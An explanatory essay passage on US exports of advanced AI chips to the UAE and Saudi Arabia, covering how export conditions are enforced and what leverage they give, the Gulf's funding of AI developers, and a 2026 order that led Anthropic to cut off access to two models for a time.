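During Trump's visit to the Gulf that month, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. According to Reuters, a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. Nvidia also agreed to supply Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, with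 18,000 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years.

The United States approved chip exports more slowly than it announced them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting conditions. Issuing permits in batches let the United States check one delivery before approving the next. The UAE had also promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

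Inspectors can count chips in a building, and moving thousands of heavy servers secretly would be difficult. Remote use is harder to police, because the owner could rent computing power to a Chinese company without moving any chips. Effective enforcement would therefore require both inspections and records of who used the chips and for what.

The clearest sign of US influence came before the largest sales. G42, an Emirati AI company that had worked closely with Chinese companies, sold its Chinese investments and began removing Huawei equipment as it sought American support. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 under an agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. As in the nuclear cases, the supplier had the most influence while the recipient was still waiting for what it wanted. That influence was also narrow, since the UAE's air force trained with China's in Xinjiang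 three months after the Microsoft deal.

The sales probably did not affect anyone's caution about AI. The announced conditions cover security, reporting and investment, but not when a developer must stop training a dangerous model. A government can draw a partner away from China without changing the partner's approach to AI safety, so a government that wants restraint has to ask for it in the terms of the sale.

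The sales also strengthen American developers, since American companies were to operate most of the UAE's chips. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in the first large data centre on the Abu Dhabi campus. The sales therefore give the US, already the leader, more compute without creating an independent counterweight to it, and they may intensify the race between American companies.

Partner states can also influence the developers they fund. In a July 2025 memo obtained by WIRED, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told staff that he was not thrilled about seeking money from Gulf governments but that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. Even if the investors gained no say in Anthropic's decisions, a developer that needs a partner's capital has less freedom to oppose that partner or to delay the products that would repay the investment.

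A supplier can weaken its own influence by using it too abruptly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and to comply, the company disabled both for all customers. Access returned on 1 July. Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, reports that the order alarmed foreign governments about relying on American AI. Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, an article from The Economist, recommends local data centres as insurance against such a cut-off, partly because they can run freely available models. Many of the best such models are Chinese. A Gulf state could run a Chinese model on American chips it already has. The United States could refuse to sell it more chips but could not easily take those back.
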